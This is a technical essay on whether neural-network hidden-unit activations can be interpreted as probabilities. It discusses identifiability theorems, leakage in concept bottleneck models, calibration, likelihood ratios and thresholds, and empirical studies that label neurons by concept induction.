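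Mathematicians have also shown that sigmoid-type networks have few other exact equivalents. Héctor Sussmann proved the first such theorem in 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. The result carries over to sigmoid units because tanh is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. Under the theorem, two networks without redundant units compute the same function only if one can be turned into the other by exchanging hidden units and reversing signs (as stated in Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*). A network with ten hidden units has about 3.7 billion equivalents of this kind, but in all of them each unit's activation is either *h* or 1 − *h*, so an activation of 0.8 can become 0.2 but not 0.6.

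In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel extended the theorem to any number of layers, excluding special cases such as two biases of the same size in one layer or a weight of exactly zero. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) proves a similar result for a broad class of activation functions under milder conditions. So the premise that different hidden values can give the same outputs is true in a much narrower sense for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks.

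These theorems exclude networks with redundant units, such as a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, which can have any activation without affecting the output. Such networks are a vanishingly small share of all possible ones, but Farrugia-Roberts notes that training doesn't sample networks at random and may favour these because they are simple. The theorems also assume that the outputs agree exactly for all possible inputs, whereas training only brings the outputs close to the labels on a finite set of examples. The two brightness units in the table, for example, aren't exactly equivalent, but their totals differ by less than 0.003, which would rarely affect training noticeably.

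More importantly, a value can be fixed without being a probability. Doubling the incoming weights and bias of the eye-and-mouth unit changes its outputs from 0.82 and 0.24 to 0.95 and 0.09. The theorems imply that later layers generally can't undo this change exactly. But the network with the original unit would have a lower training error only if 0.82 and 0.24 led to better final outputs than 0.95 and 0.09.

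Training can sometimes fix the meaning of a hidden unit too. Suppose the labels record whether a picture comes from a family album. This is true of 60 per cent of pictures with faces and 10 per cent of the others, and nothing else in a picture helps predict it. If *p* is the probability of a face given the picture, the best possible output is 0.1 + 0.5*p*. Take a network with one hidden sigmoid unit and an output unit that adds up its inputs, and suppose *p* is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of continuously varying inputs. By Sussmann's theorem, the network can produce this output for all inputs only if its hidden activation is *p* or 1 − *p*. Training that succeeded completely would therefore make the hidden activation equal the probability that a face is present, or that none is, even though the labels don't record faces.

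The argument shows that the guarantee for output units does not extend to hidden units, though a hidden activation can still be a probability. In the album example, the face probability emerged because the presence of a face was the only thing in the picture that affected the label, and because only one unit could carry that information. Few real tasks meet both conditions. Species, diagnoses and next words depend on many properties of the input, and a hidden unit can help predict them by carrying information about several properties at once.

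### Hidden units that do have labels

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks in which some hidden units have their own labels during training. Each of these units predicts a concept chosen by people, such as "bone spurs" in an X-ray, and the network then predicts a final target, such as the severity of arthritis, from the concept values alone. If labels were all that hidden units lacked, these units should output the probabilities of their concepts.

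The outcome depends on how the two halves learn. In independent training, the first half learns to predict concepts from inputs, and the second half learns to predict the target from the true concept labels. Sequential training differs in that the second half learns from the first half's predictions. In both cases, the concept units are the output units of the first half, and Richard and Lippmann's result applies to them. Joint training adjusts everything at once to reduce a combined error:

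target error + *λ* × concept error

The number *λ* sets how much the concept error counts toward the total error. Under joint training, the correct probability no longer has to give the lowest total error, because moving away from it raises the concept error only slightly. If the probability of a concept is 0.7 and its unit outputs 0.8, the average squared error for the concept rises only from 0.21 to 0.22. The unit could output 0.8 for one species of bird and 0.6 for another, even if the concept is equally probable in both. Both values count as "yes" at a threshold of 0.5, so the concept's measured accuracy stays the same, but the second half of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart.

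Researchers call this leakage. A concept unit leaks if its value carries information that the concept's true label does not, usually information about the final target. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict a standard grade of osteoarthritis severity from knee X-rays, using only one concept unit at a time. For comparison, another model predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. For one of the ten concepts, this model had a typical error of 0.80 grades, while the jointly trained network had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. Its one unit must have carried a lot of information about the grade besides the concept. Under independent training the error was 0.79, about the same as with the true concept. The concepts in this dataset are graded, so the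 unit's values were never probabilities, but the experiment shows that a second objective can largely determine what a labelled unit encodes.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a similar effect when a concept was missing. The target was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept units for only two of the numbers. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875 on the target, while the jointly trained network scored 0.999. Each of its two concept units still ranked its own concept almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 or 0.98, but also predicted the missing third concept with a score of about 0.75.

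### Leakage without any incentive

Joint training rewards leakage, but concept units also leak under sequential training, when they are trained first, without the target. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained two units to detect "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two activations. The correct probability of both concepts was 0 for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

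The two activations were not exactly 0, and the small differences between them reflected the shapes of the digits. The activation for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86 per cent accuracy. The second network could use the differences even though they meant nothing as confidences.

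Concepts without any meaning leak too. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made up to 100 concepts, each of which split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 into two groups by an arbitrary rule about their pixels. They trained some networks to predict whether the digit was even from yes-or-no labels for the concepts, and others to predict it from the concept units' graded values.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no labels | Accuracy with graded values |
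|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99 per cent. Even yes-or-no answers carry a lot of information if there are enough of them, but the graded values always carried more. A theorem in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain this. It applies to images that are described by *d* numbers and whose classes a linear rule can separate. If the number of random graded concepts is large enough relative to *d*, their values almost certainly keep the classes separable. Good accuracy on the target is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the concept values as measures of those concepts.

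Sequential and joint leakage affect the confidence reading differently. Suppose that after sequential training, a face unit outputs 0.95 for faces seen from the front and 0.7 for possible faces in profile, and that both values match how often a face is present. The unit is calibrated, but a later layer can use 0.7 as a sign of a profile. The true label is 1 for both kinds of face and doesn't contain this information, so the unit leaks by the usual definition, even though its activation is still a correct probability. Joint training can also move the activation away from that probability.

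### Measuring leakage

Measuring concept accuracy often misses leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two yes-or-no concepts, with the target "at least one of them is present". When they gave the concepts very little weight (*λ* = 0.01), the first concept's unit had activations distributed more like the target than like the concept. With *λ* = 1, the distortion was milder. Concept accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was essentially the same as in a network that could not leak, but the activations still varied with the other concept and with the target.

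In another comparison, Parisini and colleagues trained two networks to recognise properties of simple three-dimensional shapes, then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones. Before the replacement, both networks predicted the concepts and the target perfectly to three decimal places. The replacement did not harm one network, but the other's accuracy on the target was 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. That network's second half had learned to rely on details of the graded values that are absent from a plain 0 or 1.

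To measure leakage directly, they use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true label *c* and activation *ĉ*, and a target *y*, the score is

leakage = [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*), or 0 if this is negative

Here *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the target. A score of 0.05 means the activation removes 5 percentage points more of the uncertainty about the target than the true concept label does. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this score and the harm from inserting true concept values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

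Parisini and colleagues also used the score to look for causes of leakage. Raising *λ* reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts needed for the target, and in 7 of 9 when the second half of the network was too simple for the task. These causes fit the album example, where a hidden unit held the probability of a face because the task needed nothing else. When the target depends on something that no concept unit represents, the existing units tend to encode it.

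*CBM-Bench* (2026) has since included the score in a standard set of tests. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for ordinary concept bottleneck models and 0.098 for a type that represents each concept with a list of numbers. A low score doesn't prove that a network relies on its concepts properly, because a third type scored only 0.002 even though it predicts the target from the image instead of from its concepts.

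*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer describe the images, then retrains the network. If a network's predictions depend on the meaning of its concepts, it should now do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes. The paper's proposed model passed. A model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly, because its final layer predicted the class from the graded concept values.

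The surest way to prevent leakage is to convert each activation to 0 or 1 before passing it on, and to train the second half of the network on true labels. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in networks trained this way. But the conversion removes the difference between 0.55 and 0.99, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) treats that information about uncertainty as worth preserving. A later layer that receives graded values can use them as confidences, but it can also use any other information they contain.

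### Is leakage a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost never complete. In one of his tests, networks had to identify a bird's species with only 22 labelled concepts. A network designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. Another, with 500 additional unlabelled units that could carry other information, was right 73.3 per cent of the time. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with ranking scores of 0.939 and 0.937.

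This is a strong argument about usefulness, and it partly supports the confidence reading too. If other units can carry the additional information, the network depends less on the labelled units to carry it. But adding such units is not enough by itself. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit for their missing third concept, it did not reliably come to represent that concept, and the labelled units still leaked. Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training error that measures how well the network predicts the target after the experimenter sets the concept units to their true values. The second half of the network then has to treat those units as statements about the concepts. His evidence that the concepts remain meaningful consists of ranking scores, the effects of setting concepts by hand, and the weights of the final layer, none of which shows that an activation of 0.7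 means a 70 per cent probability that the concept is present.

The same term can give meaning to hidden units that have no concept error. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned a concept to each of 22 hidden units in an ordinary network. During training he sometimes set these units to the true concept values, but he never penalised their own activations for differing from those values. The activations still came to rank pictures by the assigned concepts, with an average score of 0.808. The later layers had learned to treat a 1 in a unit as the presence of its concept, and this was apparently enough to make the earlier layers produce high values when the concept was there. Ordinary training does not include the step of setting hidden units to concept values. Even with that step, a score of 0.808 leaves many pictures in the wrong order, so the activations were far from reliable probabilities.

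## Turning an activation into a probability and a yes-or-no decision

Someone with enough labelled pictures can work out how probable it is that a face is present at each value of a hidden unit's activation, even if the activation itself isn't a probability. They can also pick a threshold and count every activation above it as a yes. Both steps need information from outside the unit, such as how common faces are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

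### A face detector trained without labels

Around 2010, researchers typically trained face detectors on large collections of labelled pictures, often with a box around each face. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) tested whether a network could develop a face detector without labels. The idea came partly from some neuroscience experiments, which suggested that single neurons respond selectively to faces, or even to particular people.

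They trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input. Training reduced the sum of the difference between each frame and its reconstruction and a penalty that kept most units inactive. It used no labels for whether a frame contained a face.

Le and colleagues then tested every neuron on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these pictures, placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between, and recorded the accuracy of the best one. The best neuron in the network classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face".

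| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without pictures of faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% |

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold using the test pictures, so the neuron would probably do slightly worse on new ones. But they chose the best untrained neuron and the best template the same way, and both scored much lower. Most of the improvement must therefore come from training, and the drop to 72.5 per cent suggests that the improvement depended on having faces in the training pictures.

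The face neuron's activation can't be read directly as a probability, because it can be negative. The last step in each stage of the network subtracts a weighted average of nearby units' values and divides the result by a measure of how large those values are. The output therefore depends on the neuron's neighbours as well as its own input, and it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Faces tended to produce values above 0 and other pictures values below 0, but the two histograms overlapped, and a probability would be most useful for pictures in the overlap.

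### What a value means at different base rates

To convert activations into probabilities, an observer groups labelled pictures into ranges of activation and compares the percentages of faces and of other pictures that fall into each range. In the table below, whose figures are invented, one range contains 28 per cent of all faces and 7 per cent of all other pictures. A value in this range is four times as common among faces, so its likelihood ratio is 4, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a face by 4.

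If half of the pictures contain faces, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the probability is 0.80. If 35 per cent do, as in Le and colleagues' test set, the probability is 0.68. If only 3 per cent do, it is 0.11.

| Activation | Share of faces | Share of other pictures | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 50% are faces | If 35% are | If 3% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 4% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
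| −1 to 0 | 16% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| 0 to 1 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 2 | 28% | 7% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Above 2 | 22% | 1% | 22 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

All three base rates have a counterpart in the original experiment. For their main histogram, Le and colleagues removed pictures until faces and other pictures were equally common, so anyone reading probabilities directly from that chart is assuming a base rate of one half. The full test set had 35 per cent. To check the training frames, they ran a standard face-finding program on 100,000 small patches and found faces in fewer than 3 per cent. (The share of whole frames with a face was probably higher, because each patch covered less than a tenth of a frame.)

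As with the eye-and-mouth unit, the activation for a given picture doesn't change with the base rate, so it can be the correct probability in at most one of the three collections. It does carry information about the probability, because higher values go with higher probabilities in every column, but the observer supplied the labels and the base rate. (A neuron could carry this information because it measures something else, such as how closely a picture resembles a typical face.)

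The likelihood ratios also depend on the choice of pictures. Le and colleagues compared faces with randomly chosen objects, and a comparison with masks, dolls and animals' heads would probably put many more non-faces in the upper activation ranges. More generally, Wilam (2026) notes in *Calibrated concept profiles* that reading a concept from a neuron gives a distribution of values over inputs the researcher chose. The method therefore requires researchers to report how they sampled the inputs and how much the result changes when they resample.

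### Reliability curves and fitted corrections

A reliability curve shows whether a unit's outputs already match how often the concept is present. The observer groups inputs by output, for example from 0.6 to 0.7, and plots the share of each group that contains the concept against the group's average output. The points for a calibrated unit lie on the diagonal. If 40 per cent of the pictures with outputs near 0.65 contain a face, that group's point lies below the diagonal, and outputs in that range are too high.

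Training with labels doesn't ensure that even output units are well calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examines an image classifier whose output is supposed to give the probability that a picture contains a vehicle. The paper reports that the scores were badly calibrated, although they lay between 0 and 1 and added up to one across the classes. A correction curve fitted afterwards turned them into well-calibrated probabilities.

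Such corrections come in several forms, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes the main ones. Platt scaling puts the value *v* through a sigmoid with two fitted numbers:

*p* = sigmoid(*a* × *v* + *b*)

The method works for a value on any scale, so an observer could apply it to the face neuron. The number *a* stretches or compresses the scale, and *b* shifts it. If only the base rate changes, only *b* needs correcting, like the bias of the eye-and-mouth unit. If the base rate falls from the test set's 35 per cent to 3 per cent, the correction lowers *b* by 2.87, and the probability drops from 0.68 to 0.11.

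Isotonic calibration assumes only that the curve never falls. It sorts the inputs by output and merges neighbouring groups whenever a higher output goes with a lower share of positives. For example, if three groups of equal size contain 20, 50 and 40 per cent faces, it merges the last two and gives both a probability of 0.45. *Automatic detection of Ellerman bombs using Deep Learning* (2025) applies this method to a network that detects small bursts in the Sun's atmosphere, so that an output of 0.6 should mean a 60 per cent chance of a burst. The paper fits the correction to both the training and validation examples, to cover as many output values as possible. The corrected probabilities may be too extreme, because networks usually separate the examples they trained on better than new ones.

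If a correction always gives higher original values higher probabilities, it changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the inputs. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026) proves this for a model that selects changes to proteins. Measures that depend only on ranking, such as the scores in the experiments on concept bottleneck models, therefore can't show whether a unit is calibrated.

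Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A unit that output 0.35 for every picture in a collection with 35 per cent faces would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish a face from a chair. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error* separates a calibrated output from one that equals the true probability for each input. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) calls the stricter property complete calibration. A reliability curve can't test for it, because the curve averages over all inputs that receive the same output. If a unit gives 0.7 to both clear portraits and blurred shapes, that value can be right on average but too low for every portrait and too high for every blurred shape.

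### Hits and false alarms

A threshold replaces the graded value with a yes or a no. Its hit rate is the share of faces that it counts as faces, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other pictures that it counts as faces. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, or at least lowers neither. The invented activations give these results:

| Count as a face above | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if 50% are faces | If 35% are | If 3% are |
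|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | 60% | 68.0% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| 0 | 80% | 28% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 71.0% | 77.2% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 22% | 1% | 60.5% | 71.9% | 96.7% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 97.0% |

The most accurate threshold is 0 if half of the pictures are faces and 1 if 35 per cent are. If only 3 per cent are faces, answering "no" every time is more accurate than using any threshold in the table, because even a picture with an activation above 2 is more likely not to be a face. Le and colleagues' best threshold was likewise the best for a collection with 35 per cent faces.

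A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. A useless unit produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a perfect one reaches a hit rate of 100 per cent with no false alarms. The area under the curve is the ranking score from the concept bottleneck experiments, and it is about 0.83 for the invented neuron. The slope of the curve between two thresholds is the likelihood ratio for activations between them. For instance, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 28 points to the hit rate and 7 to the false-alarm rate, so the slope is 4. Converting this ratio into a probability also requires the base rate, which the curve does not contain.

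A single accuracy figure is much less informative, because it doesn't separate missed faces from false alarms. At 81.7 per cent accuracy, the face neuron made about 6,770 mistakes. If all of them were missed faces, the hit rate would be 48 per cent and every "yes" would be correct. If all of them were false alarms, the neuron would find every face but also respond to 28 per cent of the other pictures. In a collection with 3 per cent faces, only about one "yes" in ten would then be correct. The neuron presumably made both kinds of mistake, since its histograms overlapped.

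Similar problems affect claims about other detectors. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 5,000 hidden units in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Earlier researchers had often identified detectors by taking the 60 pictures that activated a unit most strongly and counting how many showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues used an average of about 720 correctly classified pictures per category, so even 60 matching pictures would cover only a twelfth of a typical category and leave the unit's response to the rest unmeasured.

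Gale and colleagues instead searched, for each unit, for the category and threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Even the most selective units missed many pictures in their category, responded to many pictures outside it, or both. They found the same problems in units that earlier work had called object detectors in two other networks, and concluded that image classifiers of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on a strict definition of an object detector. Many of these units responded more to one category than to others, so an observer could still use their values as evidence that the category is present.

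### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The most accurate threshold is the best one only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Take a program that blurs faces in street photographs to protect people's privacy. Missing a face may be nine times as costly as blurring a shop sign by mistake. If *p* is the probability of a face, and a false alarm costs 1,

expected cost of answering "no" = 9 × *p*

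expected cost of answering "yes" = 1 × (1 − *p*)

Answering "yes" has the lower expected loss when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 0.1. More generally, the probability threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss.

To apply the rule, the observer first has to convert the activation into a probability. In the invented example, a probability above 0.1 corresponds to an activation above −1 if 35 per cent of the pictures contain faces, but above 1 if only 3 per cent do. The neuron and the harm from each kind of error are the same in both cases. An observer who copied the threshold from the test set to a collection where faces are rare would blur 60 per cent of the pictures without faces.

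A threshold of 0.5 is right for a calibrated probability when a false positive and a false negative are equally bad. An uncalibrated sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its weighted input is 0, and the probability of a face at that point could be anything. In the earlier example of squared activations, a threshold of 0.5 would reject the pictures that score 0.49, although 70 per cent of them contain faces. The values of a ReLU unit or the face neuron have no fixed upper limit, so 0.5 isn't even the middle of their range.

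Dawson's convention counts a unit as on at 0.9 or above and off at 0.1 or below, which leaves room for a third answer, "undecided". If the values are calibrated, the penalties for different outcomes can also justify this third answer. Suppose that either mistake has a penalty of 1 and leaving a picture undecided has a penalty of 0.1, perhaps because a person then has to check it. Answering "yes" has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, which is below 0.1 only if *p* is above 0.9. Answering "no" has an expected penalty of *p*, so it is the best answer only if *p* is below 0.1. If the unit is uncalibrated, the convention only picks out extreme values.

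The person analyzing the network chooses all of these thresholds. Whether an activation works as a yes-or-no signal within the network depends on how later layers use it.

### How often other pictures activate a labelled neuron

A series of studies led from Kansas State University reports false-alarm rates for many hidden neurons at several thresholds. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise ten types of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined the 64 neurons in a layer near its output. They labelled each neuron using concept induction, which searches for a logical description that fits one set of examples and excludes another. The first set contained the pictures that produced at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation, and the second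 contained those that produced at most 20 per cent. The descriptions were drawn from about 2 million Wikipedia categories. Pictures with activations in between were left out, so partial responses did not affect the choice of labels.

They then tested each label on pictures from Google Images. For one neuron, labelled "crosswalk", 88.7 per cent of the crosswalk pictures activated it, compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures for other labels. The 2023 paper defines "activate" as reaching 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, or 8.72. It reports that 91 per cent of crosswalk pictures reached that level in a further test, but their median activation was 4.13, so at least half of them fell below it. The counts almost certainly include every activation above 0, and *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) repeats them without the 80 per cent requirement.

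Dalal and colleagues suggested in 2023 that these percentages could serve as "a proxy for the certainty we can attach to a detection". For the crosswalk neuron, an activation above 0 has a likelihood ratio of about 3, so it is only modest evidence of a crosswalk. If 3 per cent of pictures contain crosswalks, such an activation raises the probability that a picture contains one to 9 per cent.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured what share of pictures without the labelled concept activated a neuron above 0, 20, 40 and 60 per cent of its maximum. They tested 33 concepts, some represented by several neurons together, on pictures from Google and from ADE20K, the scene collection used for the original network. The table gives these shares, with Google first and ADE20K second.

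| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 28.2% / 21.5% | 6.8% / 16.4% | 1.5% / 9.8% | 0.5% / 2.9% |
| Central reservation | 85.0% / 44.9% | 58.0% / 34.3% | 19.7% / 14.9% | 2.9% / 3.8% |
| Buffet | 32.7% / 40.1% | 12.4% / 25.8% | 3.7% / 9.5% | 0.8% / 1.8% |
| Building and dome | 78.2% / 26.2% | 45.1% / 5.9% | 14.6% / 0.9% | 2.6% / 0.0% |

Weak activations are poor evidence for many of these labels. The central-reservation neuron activated for 96 per cent of target pictures, but also for 85 per cent of the Google pictures without a central reservation, so a value just above 0 hardly distinguishes the two groups. Above 60 per cent of the maximum activation, false alarms were below 5 per cent for every concept in both collections.

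Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for any unit, even one that responds at random, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't by itself make a strong activation good evidence. The hit rate must also fall more slowly than the false-alarm rate, and the error-margin study gives hit rates only for activations above 0. For the crosswalk neuron, the median given earlier is 38 per cent of the maximum of 10.90, so slightly under half of the crosswalk pictures probably exceed 40 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent of the other Google pictures. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 30, ten times the ratio for all activations above 0. At a base rate of 3 per cent, the probability of a crosswalk would be close to one half.

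Dalal and colleagues give an example in which the buffet neuron exceeds 20 per cent of its maximum for 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet. This error margin is the share of non-buffet pictures that trigger a detection, but they conclude from it that at most about 12.4 per cent of detections at this level are wrong. If 1 per cent of pictures show a buffet, at least 93 per cent of the detections would be wrong, even if every buffet picture that activates the neuron at all passes the threshold.

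The margins also differed between the two image collections. Dalal and colleagues expected false-alarm rates to be no higher on ADE20K than on Google pictures, and a statistical test over the concepts they counted as confirmed supported this overall. But the ADE20K rate was higher for 5 of the 33 concepts at the lowest threshold and for 15 above 40 per cent of the maximum activation. At that level, the crosswalk neuron's rate rose from 1.5 per cent on Google pictures to 9.8 per cent on ADE20K. If the hit rate stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 30 to about 5. At a 3 per cent base rate, the probability that a crosswalk is present would then fall from about one half to about 14 per cent.

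Expressing activations as a share of the maximum adds to the difficulty, because one unusual picture can change the maximum and therefore every threshold. Wilam instead measures how far an activation is from the neuron's average on ordinary inputs, in units of its spread on those inputs. If the average is 3 and the spread is 2, an activation of 7 is two spreads above average. These scores make neurons easier to compare, but they still aren't probabilities.

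### Follow-up studies from 2026

The labelling method also works on another network and image collection. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures with that concept activated the neuron. For 29 of the 32 neurons, those pictures also produced significantly higher activations than other pictures did.

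A high hit rate was a poor indicator of how useful a neuron was as evidence. The crosswalk neuron activated for 81 per cent of crosswalk pictures and 23 per cent of other pictures, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. One neuron labelled "cars" had a higher hit rate, 98 per cent, but it also activated for 73 per cent of other pictures, so its likelihood ratio was only 1.3. In the statistical test, its activation was not significantly higher for cars than for other pictures.

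The 80 per cent criterion can also accept a label that is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) considers a neuron that matches a concept exactly, then removes the label from half of the inputs that contain the concept. All of the remaining labelled inputs still activate the neuron, so the incomplete label gets a perfect score on a measure based only on the share of labelled inputs that do so. Similarly, a neuron that responds to streets in general could pass as a crosswalk detector, even though its value might be good evidence only of a street. For similar reasons, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) supplements a neuron's average activation for a concept with a score for how well its values separate that concept from random pictures.

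Other labels don't even have high hit rates. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two possible concepts for one neuron from the pictures that activated it most. When they checked these on further pictures, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, but "small round beards" had a rate of only 0.26. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) looked for links between neurons and visual properties, such as texture, in pictures of crops. Only 27.4 per cent of the 48,013 neuron-property pairs they tested were confirmed on new pictures. The average rate was higher in the middle layers (40.2 per cent) than in the deep ones (12.0 per cent).

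A conversion that works for photographs may also fail for generated images. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues noticed that most of the crosswalk pictures that left their neuron inactive were computer-generated. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, tested this by generating images with the same type of scene and the same listed objects as real photographs. They compared the activations of neurons whose labels matched the objects, leaving out cases where either activation was 0. The photograph produced the higher activation in 66 per cent of pairs when they generated the image from text alone, and in 74 per cent when they also gave the generator the photograph.

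They found an even larger difference when they looked only at neurons that the photograph had activated to at least 80 per cent of their maximum. In this group, the photograph produced the higher activation in up to 96 per cent of pairs. But this selection favours the photographs, because a neuron chosen for an unusually high value on one picture will usually have a lower value on another. The comparison based on matching labels avoids this problem and still shows a clear difference. A conversion from activation to probability that was fitted to photographs would therefore tend to give too low a probability for an object in a generated image, even when the object was plainly there.

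## Confidence, amount and resemblance

Labelled pictures can show how probable a face is at each value of a unit's activation, but they don't show what the unit measures. A unit would have higher activations for most faces than for chairs whether it measured confidence that a face is present, the size of the face, or how closely the picture matches a typical face. To tell these quantities apart, a researcher has to change one while holding the others constant.

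### Five pictures with the same activation

Suppose a hidden unit that responds to faces outputs 0.6 for each of five pictures. The first shows a blurred oval that could be a face or a lampshade. The second shows a face half hidden by a wall, with the visible half in sharp focus. The third is a street scene with a small, distant but recognisable face, the fourth is a cartoon face, and the fifth is a portrait of a dog.

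Only the blurred picture leaves real doubt about whether a human face is present. A sharper photograph would settle the question and move the right confidence close to 0 or 1. A sharper picture of the half-hidden face would not change that confidence, because a viewer already knows that it is a face and can see that half of it is missing. The distant face is just as certain to be a face, although it is small. The cartoon is also clear, and the only question is whether the word "face" covers drawings. The dog is certainly not human, however much its eyes and nose resemble a person's.

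If six in ten ovals like the blurred one are human faces and the rest are lampshades, a viewer should have these confidences:

| Picture | That a real human face is in view | That a face of any kind is in view |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred oval | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half-hidden face | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Small, distant face | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Cartoon | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

A reliability curve would not show these errors if they cancelled out, as they would in a collection with three distant faces for every two dogs.

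Someone who favours the confidence reading can reply that the unit has less information than the viewer. The half-hidden face might produce the same inputs to the unit as certain patterns of leaves and shadow. If 60 per cent of the pictures that produce those inputs contain a face, then 0.6 is the correct probability given the inputs. This reply is sound, but it depends on a claim about frequencies that someone would have to check. It fails if the unit's inputs already distinguish the dog from the distant face.

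### Amount, resemblance and membership

The amount of a face can mean the share of it that is visible, or the share of the picture that it fills. If the wall slides to hide 60 per cent of the face instead of 10 per cent, the visible share falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but the probability that a face is there stays close to 1.

Resemblance is how closely an input matches the pattern to which a unit responds most. Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, suggest that primates may detect faces by "a simple template-like process", since a bare T-shaped arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth works so well as a picture of a face. A unit's weighted input is a kind of template match because, among inputs of the same overall strength, the total is highest when the activations are proportional to the unit's weights. Resemblance can change without any change in probability. If an artist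 gradually moves the eyes in a portrait apart, the portrait looks less like a typical face, but nobody doubts that it shows one.

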